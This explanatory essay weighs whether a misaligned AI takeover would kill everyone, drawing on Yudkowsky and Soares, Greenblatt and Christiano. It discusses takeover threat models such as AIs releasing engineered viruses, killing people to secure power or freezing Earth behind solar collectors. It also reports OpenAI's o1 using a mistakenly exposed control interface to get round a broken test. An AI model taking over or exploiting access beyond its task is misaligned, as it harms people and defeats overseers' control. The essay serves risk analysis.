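# Whether "everyone dies" overstates the case about misaligned AI

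## What the slogan claims and who disputes it

Some people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) expect it to kill every human being. The best-known statement of that view is the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit most closely associated with that view, and Soares is its president.

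Many people reject the warning outright, but several researchers accept most of it. They think AI systems might well seize control of the world and that this would be terrible, but they doubt it would kill everyone. Whether "everyone dies" overstates the case is mostly a dispute between these researchers and MIRI, and it is easy to confuse with the larger question of whether AI is dangerous at all.

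The book's central claim is more conditional than its title. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review for the legal and security site Lawfare, quotes the claim: if any group anywhere builds an artificial superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", and with anything like the present understanding of AI, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die." Yudkowsky and Soares add, "We do not mean that as hyperbole", which Reason's hostile review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, quotes near the top. Readers are therefore entitled to take "everyone" literally.

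In Kraus's account, the reasoning behind the claim is roughly as follows. Engineers build a modern AI system by running a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, rather than by writing it line by line. Nobody can tell from the numbers what the system will do in a new situation. Training a system to succeed also trains it to act as though it wants things, as a chess program acts as though it wants to win. Its goals may fit the training at first and diverge from it later, much as the human taste for sugar and fat evolved because it kept people fed but now leads them to eat Doritos. A superintelligence with such strange goals would defeat humanity in any conflict and would have little reason to keep people around.

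Soares gave a shorter version in a podcast interview a month after the book's publication, Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). He said that building such a machine any time soon with present methods "would be a death sentence". He added that if the AIs don't care about humans at all, and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect." The book's title leaves out both that condition and the words "tend to", and much of the argument between MIRI and its friendlier critics is about these two qualifications.

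### What the terms mean

A *superintelligence* is an AI that outperforms humans at nearly every mental task. Yudkowsky and Soares use almost the same definition, but Kraus also quotes them describing the stage they fear as "smarter than humanity collectively", which is a much stronger condition. A *misaligned* AI pursues goals its developers did not intend and would not accept. Misalignment can be mild. One of Soares's examples on the podcast was a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users more than OpenAI wanted.

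An *AI takeover* happens when misaligned AIs seize effectively all power from humans against their will. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, excludes two cases from its definition. In the first, AIs acquire their power by paying or trading with humans and largely keep their side of the bargain. In the second, some group of humans controls the AIs, so a dictator with an obedient robot army would not count as an AI takeover, however many people he killed.

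*Extinction* means the death of every human being. Greenblatt counts an outcome as extinction only if every human is dead within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. He counts people as dead if an AI rewires their brains without their consent until they are effectively different people, but not if they willingly have their minds copied into computers. The first choice raises an estimate of the chance of extinction and the second lowers it, which matters when comparing his figures with someone else's.

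*Disempowerment* means that humans permanently lose control over their future, whether or not they survive. A lasting takeover always disempowers humanity but need not make it extinct. Greenblatt mentions that an AI could boil the oceans and wreck the biosphere while keeping humans alive in a shelter. That outcome would be horrifying, but "everyone dies" would be false.

### How the message developed

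According to Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023), Yudkowsky wrote a manifesto in 1996 urging people to reach the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence far outpaces human intelligence, as fast as possible. In about 2003 he recanted because he had decided that self-improving AI would probably lead to extinction. He then spent about twenty years on research meant to prevent it.

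By 2022 Yudkowsky thought the research was failing. On April 1 that year he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". Kraus describes the post as ostensibly an April Fool's joke, but the pessimism was real. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would not solve the alignment problem (the problem of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend) and that survival was "unattainable".

A year later, a much milder statement brought the word "extinction" to a much wider public. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published the one-sentence statement on May 30, 2023, and announced it in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). It says, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists,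 and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leaders from Meta.

This statement doesn't support the stronger claim, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. It gives no probability of extinction, so people who put the chance at 1% and at 99% could both sincerely sign it. The signatories agreed that the risk deserves priority, but not that a superintelligence would kill everyone, or even that it probably would.

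Yudkowsky wanted the point made more bluntly. Palladium's article reports his view that the field should rename itself "AI notkilleveryoneism" to the extent that "AI safety" had lost sight of the danger to human existence. MIRI reorganised itself along similar lines, announcing in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* in January 2024 that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) attributes this change to the staff having grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to halt frontier development for a very long time. In its communications strategy that year, MIRI aimed to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, arguing that nothing less would stop future misaligned systems from "destroying humanity".

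The book is part of this campaign. MIRI marked its publication on September 16, 2025 with a post, *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" release day!* (2025), which offered discussion questions and support for reading groups. The book made the New York Times best-seller list of October 5, according to the article *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on Kris Yotam's wiki. It also drew endorsements from well outside the AI world, two of which Yudkowsky and Soares quote on the book's website. Jon Wolfsthal, a former national security official, repeated the book's thesis, finding a compelling case that superhuman AI "would almost certainly lead to global human annihilation". Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, did not repeat it but recommended the book as an account of the risks that highly advanced AI "could pose".

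The same language turned up on late-night television in 2026, when Daniel Kokotajlo told The Daily Show that there was a 70% chance of "all humans dead or something similarly bad". Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. When asked to clarify, he answered "extinction", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Could Make Humans Obsolete, Pose Extinction Risk, Say Ex-OpenAI Researcher*. His first phrase could also cover a future in which people survive without any say over it. "Extinction" excluded that possibility, and a viewer would have had no way to tell how much of the 70% consisted of worlds in which everybody is dead.

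### Three probabilities in one sentence

It helps to write the forecast as a product:

P(everyone dies) = P(someone builds it) × P(takeover, if someone builds it) × P(extinction, given takeover)

Here "it" is a superintelligence. Strictly, the left-hand side should read "everyone dies through an AI takeover", because humans might also use AI to start a war or plague that kills everyone. Those routes are not the main concern of Yudkowsky and Soares or of the critics discussed here.

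The book's title begins with "if", so it doesn't predict whether anyone will build the machine. It amounts to the claim that the other two probabilities, the chance of takeover and the chance of extinction given takeover, multiply to nearly 1. This is demanding because the product can reach 95% only if each probability is at least 95%, so doubt about either one is enough to reject the claim.

Consider three imaginary people, with invented numbers. All of them think it 80% likely that someone builds a superintelligence.

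| | Takeover, if someone builds it | Extinction, given takeover | Everyone dies | Takeover, but some people survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50% | 95% | 38% | 2% |
| Ben | 50% | 25% | 10% | 30% |
| Carla | 13% | 95% | 10% | under 1% |

Anna and Ben agree about how hard it is to control AI, and each puts the chance that humanity loses control of the world to machines at 40%. They disagree only about what the machines would do next, which makes Anna's estimate of the chance of extinction almost four times Ben's.

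Ben and Carla both put the chance of AI killing everyone at 10%, but Ben thinks a takeover is nearly four times as likely as Carla does. Only Carla could reasonably say that the problem is probably manageable. A reader who saw only Ben's 10% would badly underestimate how worried he is.

None of the three believes the book's title. Even Anna thinks humanity is slightly more likely than not to survive if someone builds the machine.

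The last column, "some people survive", includes both a world in which nine people in ten die and a world in which nobody dies. Someone can therefore deny that everyone would die without predicting that most people would be fine. Greenblatt, whose guess at the probability of extinction given takeover is about the same as Ben's, expects a takeover to kill around half of all living people on average.

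### Three different complaints

Critics tend to say that the slogan "goes too far". They can mean at least three things by this, and different evidence would bear on each.

**Kraus argues that takeover is not certain.** He says Yudkowsky and Soares have not settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what people will do before the first superhuman system arrives, all of which affect the chance of takeover. He never asks whether an AI that had already won would go on to kill everybody, so his review does not dispute the book's claim that it would. He still takes the danger seriously, writing that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

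The reviewer in Reason goes much further and rejects the whole argument. Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as predicting the world and steering it, and the reviewer objects that this definition assumes the conclusion, since a system can predict very well without steering anything.

Kelsey Piper, a journalist who has argued with Yudkowsky for years, is harder to classify. In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* she accepts the book's title as a conditional ("if anyone built that, everybody dies"). But she guesses that the projects then under way would produce systems that are superhuman in some respects and far short of a general superintelligence. So she doubts that anyone will build it, which is the one probability the title leaves open. She is also frustrated with the book because she thinks it proves less than it claims. For example, after reading it she was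 still unsure whether it is impossible to shape an AI's wants so that it does not kill us.

**A takeover need not kill everyone.** Greenblatt makes this complaint most directly, calling it "implausible" that everyone's death is overwhelmingly likely once misaligned AIs have taken over. His main reason is that keeping humans alive would require very little from such AIs, and they might care about it slightly. In 2023, Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, also distinguished the chance that humans die from the chance that they end up with a bad future. He saw a good chance that AI systems would take over without killing everyone.

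Neither man offers this as reassurance. Greenblatt writes in his notes for Redwood Research that survivors would still be disempowered and that the long-run future would probably be much worse. He adds that changing the estimated chance of extinction given an AI takeover from 90% to 10% shouldn't much alter what anybody does.

People often group Kokotajlo with Greenblatt and Christiano, but he does not fit neatly here. His 70% is well short of certainty, so he evidently does not think doom is guaranteed. But it is a single figure for "all humans dead or something similarly bad", which doesn't show how he would divide it between death and disempowerment, and he used MIRI's word when he could have chosen another.

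**The wording is unwise, even if it is true.** Someone could agree with every line of the book and still think putting "everyone dies" on the cover was a mistake. Piper describes a faction that leans this way, which she calls the "centrists" of the AI extinction debate. They favour studying, monitoring and auditing AI systems as these grow more powerful, and they think nobody wins people over with views that sound absurd and extreme. They also expect many of those views to turn out false, so they object to both tactics and accuracy.

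The Reason reviewer has a different worry about consequences. He or she argues that talk of inevitable mass death makes people readier to hand governments and established firms control over a powerful technology, and that it "risks inviting acts of terrorism". (Yudkowsky and Soares do caution readers against violence, in a footnote that the reviewer evidently finds too short.)

According to Piper, Yudkowsky replies that the centrists have public opinion backwards, because Americans already dislike AI. He thinks it sounds insane to them to warn that AI may end life on Earth and then ask for voluntary audits, and that a demand to ban AI outright would be more popular because it matches the size of the threat. Piper says she has no idea who is right. Arguments about a superintelligence's motives can't settle the question, since the answer depends on how ordinary people react to the message.

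## Whether a takeover would kill everyone

If billions of people are still alive after an AI takeover, whether they stay alive depends on what the AIs want and how much the AIs would have to give up to leave people alone.

Greenblatt subtitled his notes for Redwood Research "Large fractions of people will die, but literal human extinction seems unlikely". He sets out three ways a takeover could kill people. AIs might kill to win or keep power. AIs indifferent to people might make the Earth uninhabitable as a by-product of building up industry. Or AIs might have goals involving humans that are as bad for people as death.

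Yudkowsky and Soares write in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on their book's website, that the most likely outcome is that AI kills people as a by-product of pursuing other goals. Greenblatt thinks that in this case, even a very faint wish by the AI to keep humans alive could save them. Such a wish would do much less to stop an AI that needed to kill people to win a war, or one that wanted to do something terrible to them.

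### Killing to win or keep power

An AI only slightly stronger than humanity has the most reason to kill, as Christiano pointed out in a 2023 comment on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* Such an AI might have to make threats and carry them out, or might find that killing people is the only way to be sure they won't interfere. Failed takeover attempts could also kill a great many people. Greenblatt adds that with many rogue AIs in different situations, at least one is more likely to gain from something like a pandemic.

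Soares argues that an AI would have a reason to kill people even after it had taken over, because people who had just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival. He thinks destroying humanity would be easier than watching it closely enough to catch every attempt.

Christiano answers that an advanced civilisation could guard humans with much less than a trillionth of its resources and bring the chance of serious trouble from them below one in a billion. Another commenter suggested posting several superintelligent police officers to each human, which would not use many more resources than keeping the human fed. If they are right, fear of a rival is a good reason for a weak AI to kill people but a poor one for an AI that is already far ahead, so a lot depends on how strong the AI is when it takes over.

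Greenblatt also compares takeovers to human coups, which he finds surprisingly bloodless. Commenters on his Redwood Research notes objected that coup leaders want a population to rule, while an AI with enough robots would not need one. One commenter thought the simplest plan for a rogue AI would be to release an engineered virus as soon as robots could keep the economy going, because everything after that would be easier to predict.

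Greenblatt replied that rulers who live off mineral wealth don't need many citizens either, and that killing people early makes the rest respond more strongly. A patient AI can keep gaining control without that risk. He also asked how much an AI would improve its odds by killing 90% of people rather than 30%. Armies usually win long before the last enemy is dead, so "everyone dies" requires the AI to keep killing past that point.

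*John Clark Levin's Shortform*, a 2026 reply to Greenblatt, argues that a takeover would probably kill either relatively few people or everyone. Levin reasons that if humans saw the oceans start to boil, they would fight desperately, and the AI would then have to exterminate them to end the threat. He compares takeovers to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. Only a narrow range of speeds and angles kills around half of the passengers, and he thinks only a narrow range of AI abilities and intentions would kill around half of humanity.

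The analogy is loose, as Levin says himself. Passengers all go through the same impact, whereas people live on every continent and some are on submarines. But he has a fair point, which Greenblatt's notes mostly leave out, that a population fighting back changes what the AI has to do to it.

These arguments are all theoretical, since nobody has seen an AI takeover. The evidence on both sides comes from human wars and coups, whose leaders needed other humans, at least to fight for them.

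### Death as a by-product

In his 2023 post, Soares asks why an AI that is truly indifferent to humans would bother to kill them. He starts from Yudkowsky's old line that the AI neither hates nor loves you, "but you are made of atoms which it can use for something else." Living things contain energy, which is why animals eat them. Burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy that sunlight delivers to the same area in a day, according to a figure Soares says he is recalling from years ago.

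One objection is that the AI could mine asteroids and leave the Earth alone, since there is far more energy elsewhere. Soares replies that an indifferent AI will take the Sun's energy and also the energy in the biosphere, as long as the biosphere provides more energy than it takes to collect. If the AI surrounds the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), the Earth freezes and people die, even if the AI never attacks them.

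Christiano thinks that people would probably die of something more ordinary before that, because rapid industrial growth would ruin the climate. Waste heat alone could do it. Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat, which the Earth has to radiate into space along with the heat it absorbs from the Sun. A body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. So if industry adds heat H to absorbed sunlight S, and the atmosphere otherwise stays the same, the average surface temperature rises from about 288 kelvin (15°C) to roughly

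288 × (1 + H/S)^(1/4)

The Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight. Humanity now uses about 20 trillion watts, and the heat from that warms the planet by around a hundredth of a degree. A thousand times as much would warm it by about 11°C, and ten thousand times as much would bring the average temperature to about 95°C. If an economy and its energy use doubled every year, both would grow a thousandfold in ten years and ten-thousandfold in a little over thirteen. The physics is not in dispute, but how fast AIs could or would expand on the Earth's surface is guesswork.

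Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) also addresses the asteroid objection. He was answering the claim that superintelligence must be safe because the solar system is so large. The Earth covers about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sky as seen from the Sun. An AI that left a gap in its shell of collectors to let sunlight reach us would lose that share of the Sun's energy. Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods billionaire, had about $170 billion at the time, and the same share of his fortune comes to $77. Yudkowsky's point is that Arnault would hardly notice losing $77, but that doesn't mean he will send it to you.

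The theory of gains from trade doesn't guarantee that people could earn the $77. Economists since David Ricardo have known that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 26 hours of labour to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia specialises in buns and swaps some of them for Sylvania's hot dogs, the same meals take Freedonia 25 hours and Sylvania 45. But this only compares trading with not trading, and leaves out the option of seizing Sylvania and using its land for something better. Horses could still do useful work after the car arrived, but their owners sent many of them to the glue factory because the work no longer paid for the hay.

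An AI with modest wants might stop after acquiring a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky answers that if a company's AI left to live off one solar panel, the company would consider it a failure and build another, and that companies will keep building until they have something more ambitious. He adds that even a lazy AI might build a hardworking one to do its work. And if training leaves an AI with a hundred different wants, it would have a reason to keep acquiring energy even if only one of them could always be satisfied a little better with more.

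Greenblatt accepts most of this. He too thinks that everyone would die if AIs held all the power and had no reason of any kind to keep humans alive. But he disputes that they would have no reason. The two MIRI posts refute the idea that people would be safe because space is big, though neither Soares nor Yudkowsky tries to show in them that a misaligned AI would be indifferent to humans. Under his own post, Soares acknowledged "for the third time, with some exasperation" that his point was not enough to show that we will probably all die, and that a further argument has to show that AI is unlikely to care about us at all. Yudkowsky likewise says that Arnault could easily spend $77 on something he wanted.

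### What it would cost to spare people

Greenblatt thinks the main drawback for an AI of keeping humans alive would be delay. The AI would have to hold back some of its growth on Earth until it could protect them or move its industry elsewhere. He thinks the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year.

Delay matters to an AI that wants the resources of distant galaxies, because the universe is expanding and those galaxies are constantly passing out of reach. But this happens over billions of years, so a few weeks' delay loses only a tiny share of them. Greenblatt puts the loss at well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could ultimately use. Christiano independently guessed between a billionth and a trillionth, and thought the delay would be closer to a month than a year.

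Other ways to keep people alive would take fewer resources but be nastier, such as Greenblatt's shelter on a ruined Earth. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so by Yudkowsky's arithmetic 800 billion watts would power everybody alive, around five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growing food takes much more, though still very little on this scale. Scanning people's brains and running them as software might take even fewer resources, if that counts as keeping them alive.

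Christiano calculates that a trillionth of what humanity produces is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on protecting the environment, and on honouring gods they are fairly sure do not exist. He argues that if AIs were even remotely like us in this respect, their small preferences about humans would matter much more than the small gain from using humans as raw material.

These estimates seem more reliable than most in this debate. Soares did not contest them when Christiano put them to him, and Yudkowsky's figure for the gap in the shell is also below a billionth. The disagreement is about whether an AI is likely to spare humanity because doing so would take so few resources.

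### Why an AI might pay

The simplest motive for sparing people is that a misaligned AI still cares about them slightly. Christiano argued this in 2023 in reply to another of Soares's posts. He defined kindness narrowly as caring a little whether the weak beings who happen to exist get what they want. Humans have some of this kindness. They kill cows when it serves a purpose, but he thinks they would collectively give up much more than a millionth of their resources for weaker creatures. He found it odd to be confident that AIs would have less than a millionth of that amount.

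He gave two reasons to expect a trace of kindness in AIs. The first is that evolved and trained minds tend to have messy preferences with many parts, which makes it more likely that one of those parts is kind. Training would do very little to remove such a small amount of kindness, because acting on it takes almost no resources. The second is that companies train AIs to imitate human writing, much of it by kind people, and then reward them for treating users well.

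In Christiano's summary, Yudkowsky answers that human kindness came from a series of accidents. Our ancestors had to trade favours, mostly lived among relatives, could not tell exactly who was kin, and understood other people by imagining themselves in their place. An AI has no such history, so in this view there is no reason to expect it to be kind. Christiano thought this list supported his own side, because if ten separate things each push a mind towards kindness, kindness is not a fluke, and a different process might supply ten others.

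He did concede one point to Yudkowsky. Evolution shaped people while they were fairly stupid and then more or less stopped, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. If they trained it long enough on tasks where kindness was a real handicap, it would eventually lose its kindness.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* agrees with Christiano and goes further, treating survival under AI rule, with a decent standard of living, as a likely result of AIs endorsing human welfare at least slightly. Soares, by contrast, thinks that getting a superintelligence to care about people even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

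The AI might also spare humans in the hope of a reward. It may one day meet other civilisations, and some of them may want humans to have survived. Greenblatt notes that very few of them would need to care, provided those few were willing to give something in return. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* offers a variation in which the AI spares its creators to build a reputation for being stable and predictable, which a newcomer to a crowded universe might want.

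The strangest proposal is acausal trade, in which two parties who can never meet or communicate each do what the other wants because they predict that the other will do the same. An AI might spare humans because it predicts that beings beyond its reach will make more of whatever it values if and only if it spares humans.

*Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation* describes what it calls a crude version of a trade between branches of the universe. Humans in another branch, who never built an AI obsessed with paperclips, would make some paperclips if they predicted that the AI here would treat its humans well. A related idea is to make the AI doubt that it has really won. People who had succeeded in controlling AI could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have won, and reward the ones that behave kindly. An AI that really had won could not rule out being in one of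 these simulations. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces this idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson.

Two of the main critics of the slogan rely on this idea, though it can sound like science fiction. Christiano said that such considerations mattered more to him than the AI's own kindness. Soares has looked at one branch of the theory several times and says it has always seemed like "mumbojumbo" to him. He finds it plausible that an AI would store records of human brains and sell them to aliens, but he regards this as kindly aliens rescuing people after a disaster, not as a reason to expect the AI to leave people alone.

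His more specific objection is that someone has to give up resources to buy humans' survival. The universe may contain generous beings, but they could use their resources for endless other things, and he asks why they would choose humans over giant gold obelisks. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes added that some buyers might want free people on a living planet, while others might want a frozen copy or a well-kept zoo. Greenblatt thought it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something about as bad for humans as death.

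Nobody can currently test any of this. The trade argument works only if buyers exist and the AI believes in them and cares about such deals before it has destroyed what they want to buy. Greenblatt himself says it isn't obvious that an AI would care about these mechanisms. Slight care is a less exotic motive, and humans are at least one known example of it.

### When caring a little is not enough

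A commenter on Greenblatt's notes argued that caring slightly about something does not mean spending a small share of your resources on it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents will stock his pantry only with peaches, not with 1% apples, unless he also likes variety. In the same way, an AI might mildly prefer that humans survive and still never find keeping them alive the best use of any resource. A billionth of the reachable universe may be a whole galaxy, with a hundred billion stars that the AI could use for something it likes better.

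Greenblatt agreed that an AI might prefer humans to survive, all else being equal, and still not give up a galaxy for them. He replied that by slight caring he meant something different, a willingness to set aside a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, however large they are.

A made-up case shows how much these differ. Suppose one AI would give up at most one star's worth of resources to keep humanity alive. If sparing humanity required a galaxy, it would refuse, even if the galaxy were only a billionth of its resources. A second AI, willing to give up a billionth of its resources, would spare humanity in that case. It would still do so if the universe and the resources required were both a thousand times larger. The small share of resources needed to spare people therefore matters a great deal to the second kind of AI but not to the first.

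Greenblatt says that even fairly utilitarian people, who judge actions by their total consequences, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. The commenter agreed that this describes people, and also committees whose members each get a share of the budget. But he thought it was a poor description of a typical agent that developers have trained by rewarding it for results. Another participant called it "absolutely bonkers" to expect a superintelligence to share the human habit of ignoring how large the stakes are.

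Neither side proved its case, but the objection means Greenblatt has to show more. He has to show that keeping humans alive would take few of an AI's resources, that the AI would probably have some trace of goodwill toward them, and that this goodwill would lead it to set aside a share of its resources for them. Nobody knows how to predict the last of these about a mind that does not exist yet.

Even an AI that gives to good causes could run out of resources for them. A later commenter suggested that an AI might want to give a small share to each of a vast number of things, of which humanity is only one. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about Arnault, who would go broke before giving $77 to each of three billion causes, and there are far more possible causes than that.

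Greenblatt lists further ways goodwill might fail. The AI could be impatient, so that a month's delay now matters much more to it than a billionth of the distant future. He thinks most kinds of impatience would also make a takeover less likely, because an impatient AI gains less from a long effort to control the universe and has more reason to accept a deal with humans today. The AI could also simply never get round to acting on its goodwill. Human organisations are very bad at tiny tasks unrelated to their main work. Greenblatt thinks AIs running a vast industrial expansion might manage better, and considers this failure plausible but unlikely.

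Competition between AIs is a bigger worry. If several AIs are racing one another, AIs as a group lose almost nothing from a delay of a few days, but any one of them could lose a large part of its share by slowing down alone. Each might therefore prefer a world with humans in it and still be unable to slow down without losing too much to the others. Christiano considered this kind of conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Soares does not expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive lead and end them early.

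So each camp's forecast weakens its own conclusion about whether everyone would die. A single AI that leaps far ahead of everyone would have little to fear from humans and no rivals to race, which removes two of the best reasons to kill people. MIRI thinks such a leap is more likely than its critics do. The critics tend to expect slower progress and several competing AIs, in which case both reasons remain. MIRI's conclusion then depends almost entirely on the AI being indifferent to humans, while the critics' depends on the AIs managing to coordinate.

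### Caring about the wrong thing

An AI that cares a little about humans may not want what humans want. In the 2023 discussion, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about these problems for many years, asked Christiano why only small benevolent preferences should survive training. He argued that an AI that can devote a trillionth of its resources to respecting the wishes of weaker beings could as easily devote a trillionth to enjoying the suffering of its enemies or exercising arbitrary power over others. He said that from a selfish point of view he might prefer an AI that killed everyone.

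Christiano agreed that an AI could have preferences about humans that conflict with what humans want. He doubted that spite would be common, because he could not see what an AI would gain from it during training. An AI might make threats, but he expected it to use them to achieve other goals, not to value them for their own sake. Wei Dai suggested that spite could arise if developers trained AIs against one another to make them more competitive, or if they tried to teach AIs a sense of justice and unintentionally made them vindictive too.

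Greenblatt considers this the least important of his three causes of death, though not a negligible one. Humans feature heavily in an AI's training, so it could end up with an odd fixation on them. But he expects most AIs, after thinking it over, to settle on goals less specific than doing something to the humans now alive. He also mentions that an AI might carry out a threat against someone by harming people they care about, and that this harm could be worse than death.

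Yudkowsky and Soares worry more about well-meaning preferences that go wrong. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page on their book's website, they point out that even people who love nature might remove the mosquitoes that kill children if they could, and they argue that an AI that liked humans would probably want to change them too. Soares had made a similar point to Christiano, saying he might pay $5 to give all the fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them grow into creatures that understood friendship.

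The If Anyone Builds It website describes several possible outcomes if an AI did pick up a small preference for "free people getting what they want". The AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might separate people so they could not hurt each other, and let most of them ruin their own minds. It might hold everyone to the morals of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or decide that all living things count as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, which outnumber every other animal. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that these are illustrations, not forecasts.

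This is a persuasive argument that the future would be bad, but a weaker argument that everyone would die, because in most of these examples people are alive and suffering. Someone who found all the examples plausible should expect more survivors than the book's title allows, though living in terrible conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares do say that even a few happy humans in a terrarium would be unlikely, but mostly because an AI would have to care about people in just the right way. A wider range of preferences would lead an AI to keep people alive.

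Greenblatt argues that one fairly natural kind of caring, respecting what existing beings want, avoids most of these problems. He asked what humans would do if they ran the galaxy and met aliens who wanted to stay on their own planet and not have it turned into computers. He doubted that humans would do anything the aliens would consider as bad as being killed. Some of the people he was arguing with were less sure. One said the benefits might lead us to turn the aliens into software against their will.

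### Evidence from present systems

Very little of this argument rests on experiments with AI. The main exception is Yudkowsky's claim that training a system to solve hard problems makes it pursue them tenaciously. His example in 2024 was o1, an early OpenAI model that reasoned at length before answering. In an OpenAI security test, o1 had to break into a server and retrieve a piece of text, but a fault in the test kept the server from starting. The model scanned the network and found a control interface that the testers had exposed by mistake. When it could not repair the server, it used the interface to launch a new copy with a command that printed the text.

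Nobody had taught o1 that trick. OpenAI had rewarded it for reaching correct answers, which involves noticing errors and trying another route. The case is decent evidence for what Yudkowsky calls "going hard" on a task. It is weak evidence that such a system would want all the sunlight in the solar system, since retrieving the text completed the task. He relies on theoretical arguments about unlimited wants to support that further claim.

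The behaviour of current AI systems is compatible with both sides' views on whether AIs would care about people. These systems are considerate most of the time, which is roughly what Christiano would predict from the way companies train them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI can act nicely 95% of the time for many reasons, few of which would still produce nice behaviour once it was much smarter and could reshape the world. Tests of today's models can show how they act while people are still in charge of them, but not how they would act if they had that much power.

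Levin draws a different lesson from current models, which he says usually defy people because they have slipped into a hallucinating, psychotic or openly malicious persona, and seldom because they have calculated that defiance would serve their goals. If that remained true of much stronger systems, how much they would give up by sparing humanity might hardly affect what they did. An AI in that condition could kill everyone even if doing so greatly set back its own goals. Greenblatt responds to worries of this kind by arguing that developers select AIs for competence, which should weed out the more obvious sorts of irrationality, but he does not claim that it would weed out all of them.

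## How likely extinction is if AI takes over

Greenblatt put numbers on most of these considerations in his notes for Redwood Research. If misaligned AIs take over, he thinks there is about a 25% chance that everyone dies, and he puts the expected death toll at about half of all living people. He calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative, but he shows most of his working, so readers can change his numbers and see how the estimates change.

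### Greenblatt's calculation

He begins with industrial expansion. He puts the chance that AIs have at least a small motive to keep humans alive at about 85%, whether they care slightly themselves or expect someone else to reward them. He thinks there is about a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, for instance because the AIs are impatient or racing one another. The chance that a motive exists and is enough is therefore

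0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

or around 70%.

He then allows for perhaps a 30% chance that AIs would devote more than a thousandth of their resources to keeping humans alive, since a motive that strong would probably overcome the obstacles. This lowers the 20% to 15% and raises the product to 72%. Some AIs might also not want to expand quickly, which improves humanity's odds a little more. He ends up with a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

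Greenblatt doesn't explain how he gets from 25% to 15%, but his other figures suggest a way. He gives a 15% chance that the AIs have no motive to spare people, in which case he expects everyone to die. The chance that they have a motive but it fails is 85% × 15%, or about 13%. These add up to 28%, and reducing that by a tenth for AIs that don't expand quickly leaves 25%. About 14 of those 25 points come from AIs with no motive to spare people, which nearly accounts for his 15%.

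If this reconstruction is right, he assumes that some people almost always survive when AIs have a motive to spare them but the motive is insufficient. That seems optimistic, because an AI that intends to save people but never acts on that intention would leave no more survivors than one that never cared.

The other two causes add less to the risk of extinction. Greenblatt gives a 4% chance that AIs with hostile or strange goals concerning humans would cause extinction. He guesses that if industrial expansion does not kill everyone, the takeover itself would kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone.

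| Cause | Chance of extinction, given takeover |
|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% |
| Hostile goals | 4% |
| The takeover itself | 5% |
| Total | 24%, which he rounds to 25% |

Adding the figures counts some worlds twice, because humanity can die out only once. Correcting for the overlap gives a total of between 22% and 23%. The difference is trivial here but becomes large if the first figure rises.

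In the 75% of cases without extinction, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die. His total for expected deaths is

25% + (75% × 35%) = 51%

This is an average over very different outcomes, and it does not mean he thinks a takeover would most likely kill half of humanity. He says the takeover itself could kill most people or almost nobody.

He had discussed deaths of that kind a year earlier, in the comments on MIRI's 2024 communications strategy. He imagined AIs releasing a bioweapon or starting a world war, and guessed that the death toll would be around a billion, with wide uncertainty in both directions. For comparison, he calculated that a war as deadly as the Second World War, relative to population, would now kill about 300 million people. His later average of 25% comes to about two billion deaths. The two guesses are compatible because a few enormous death tolls pull the average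 well above the typical case.

### Who counts as dead

These figures depend on Greenblatt's definitions, including his rule that extinction counts only if it happens within 300 years. He would not count it as extinction if AIs kept a few thousand people alive for 400 years and then let them die, or if people freely chose to end the species.

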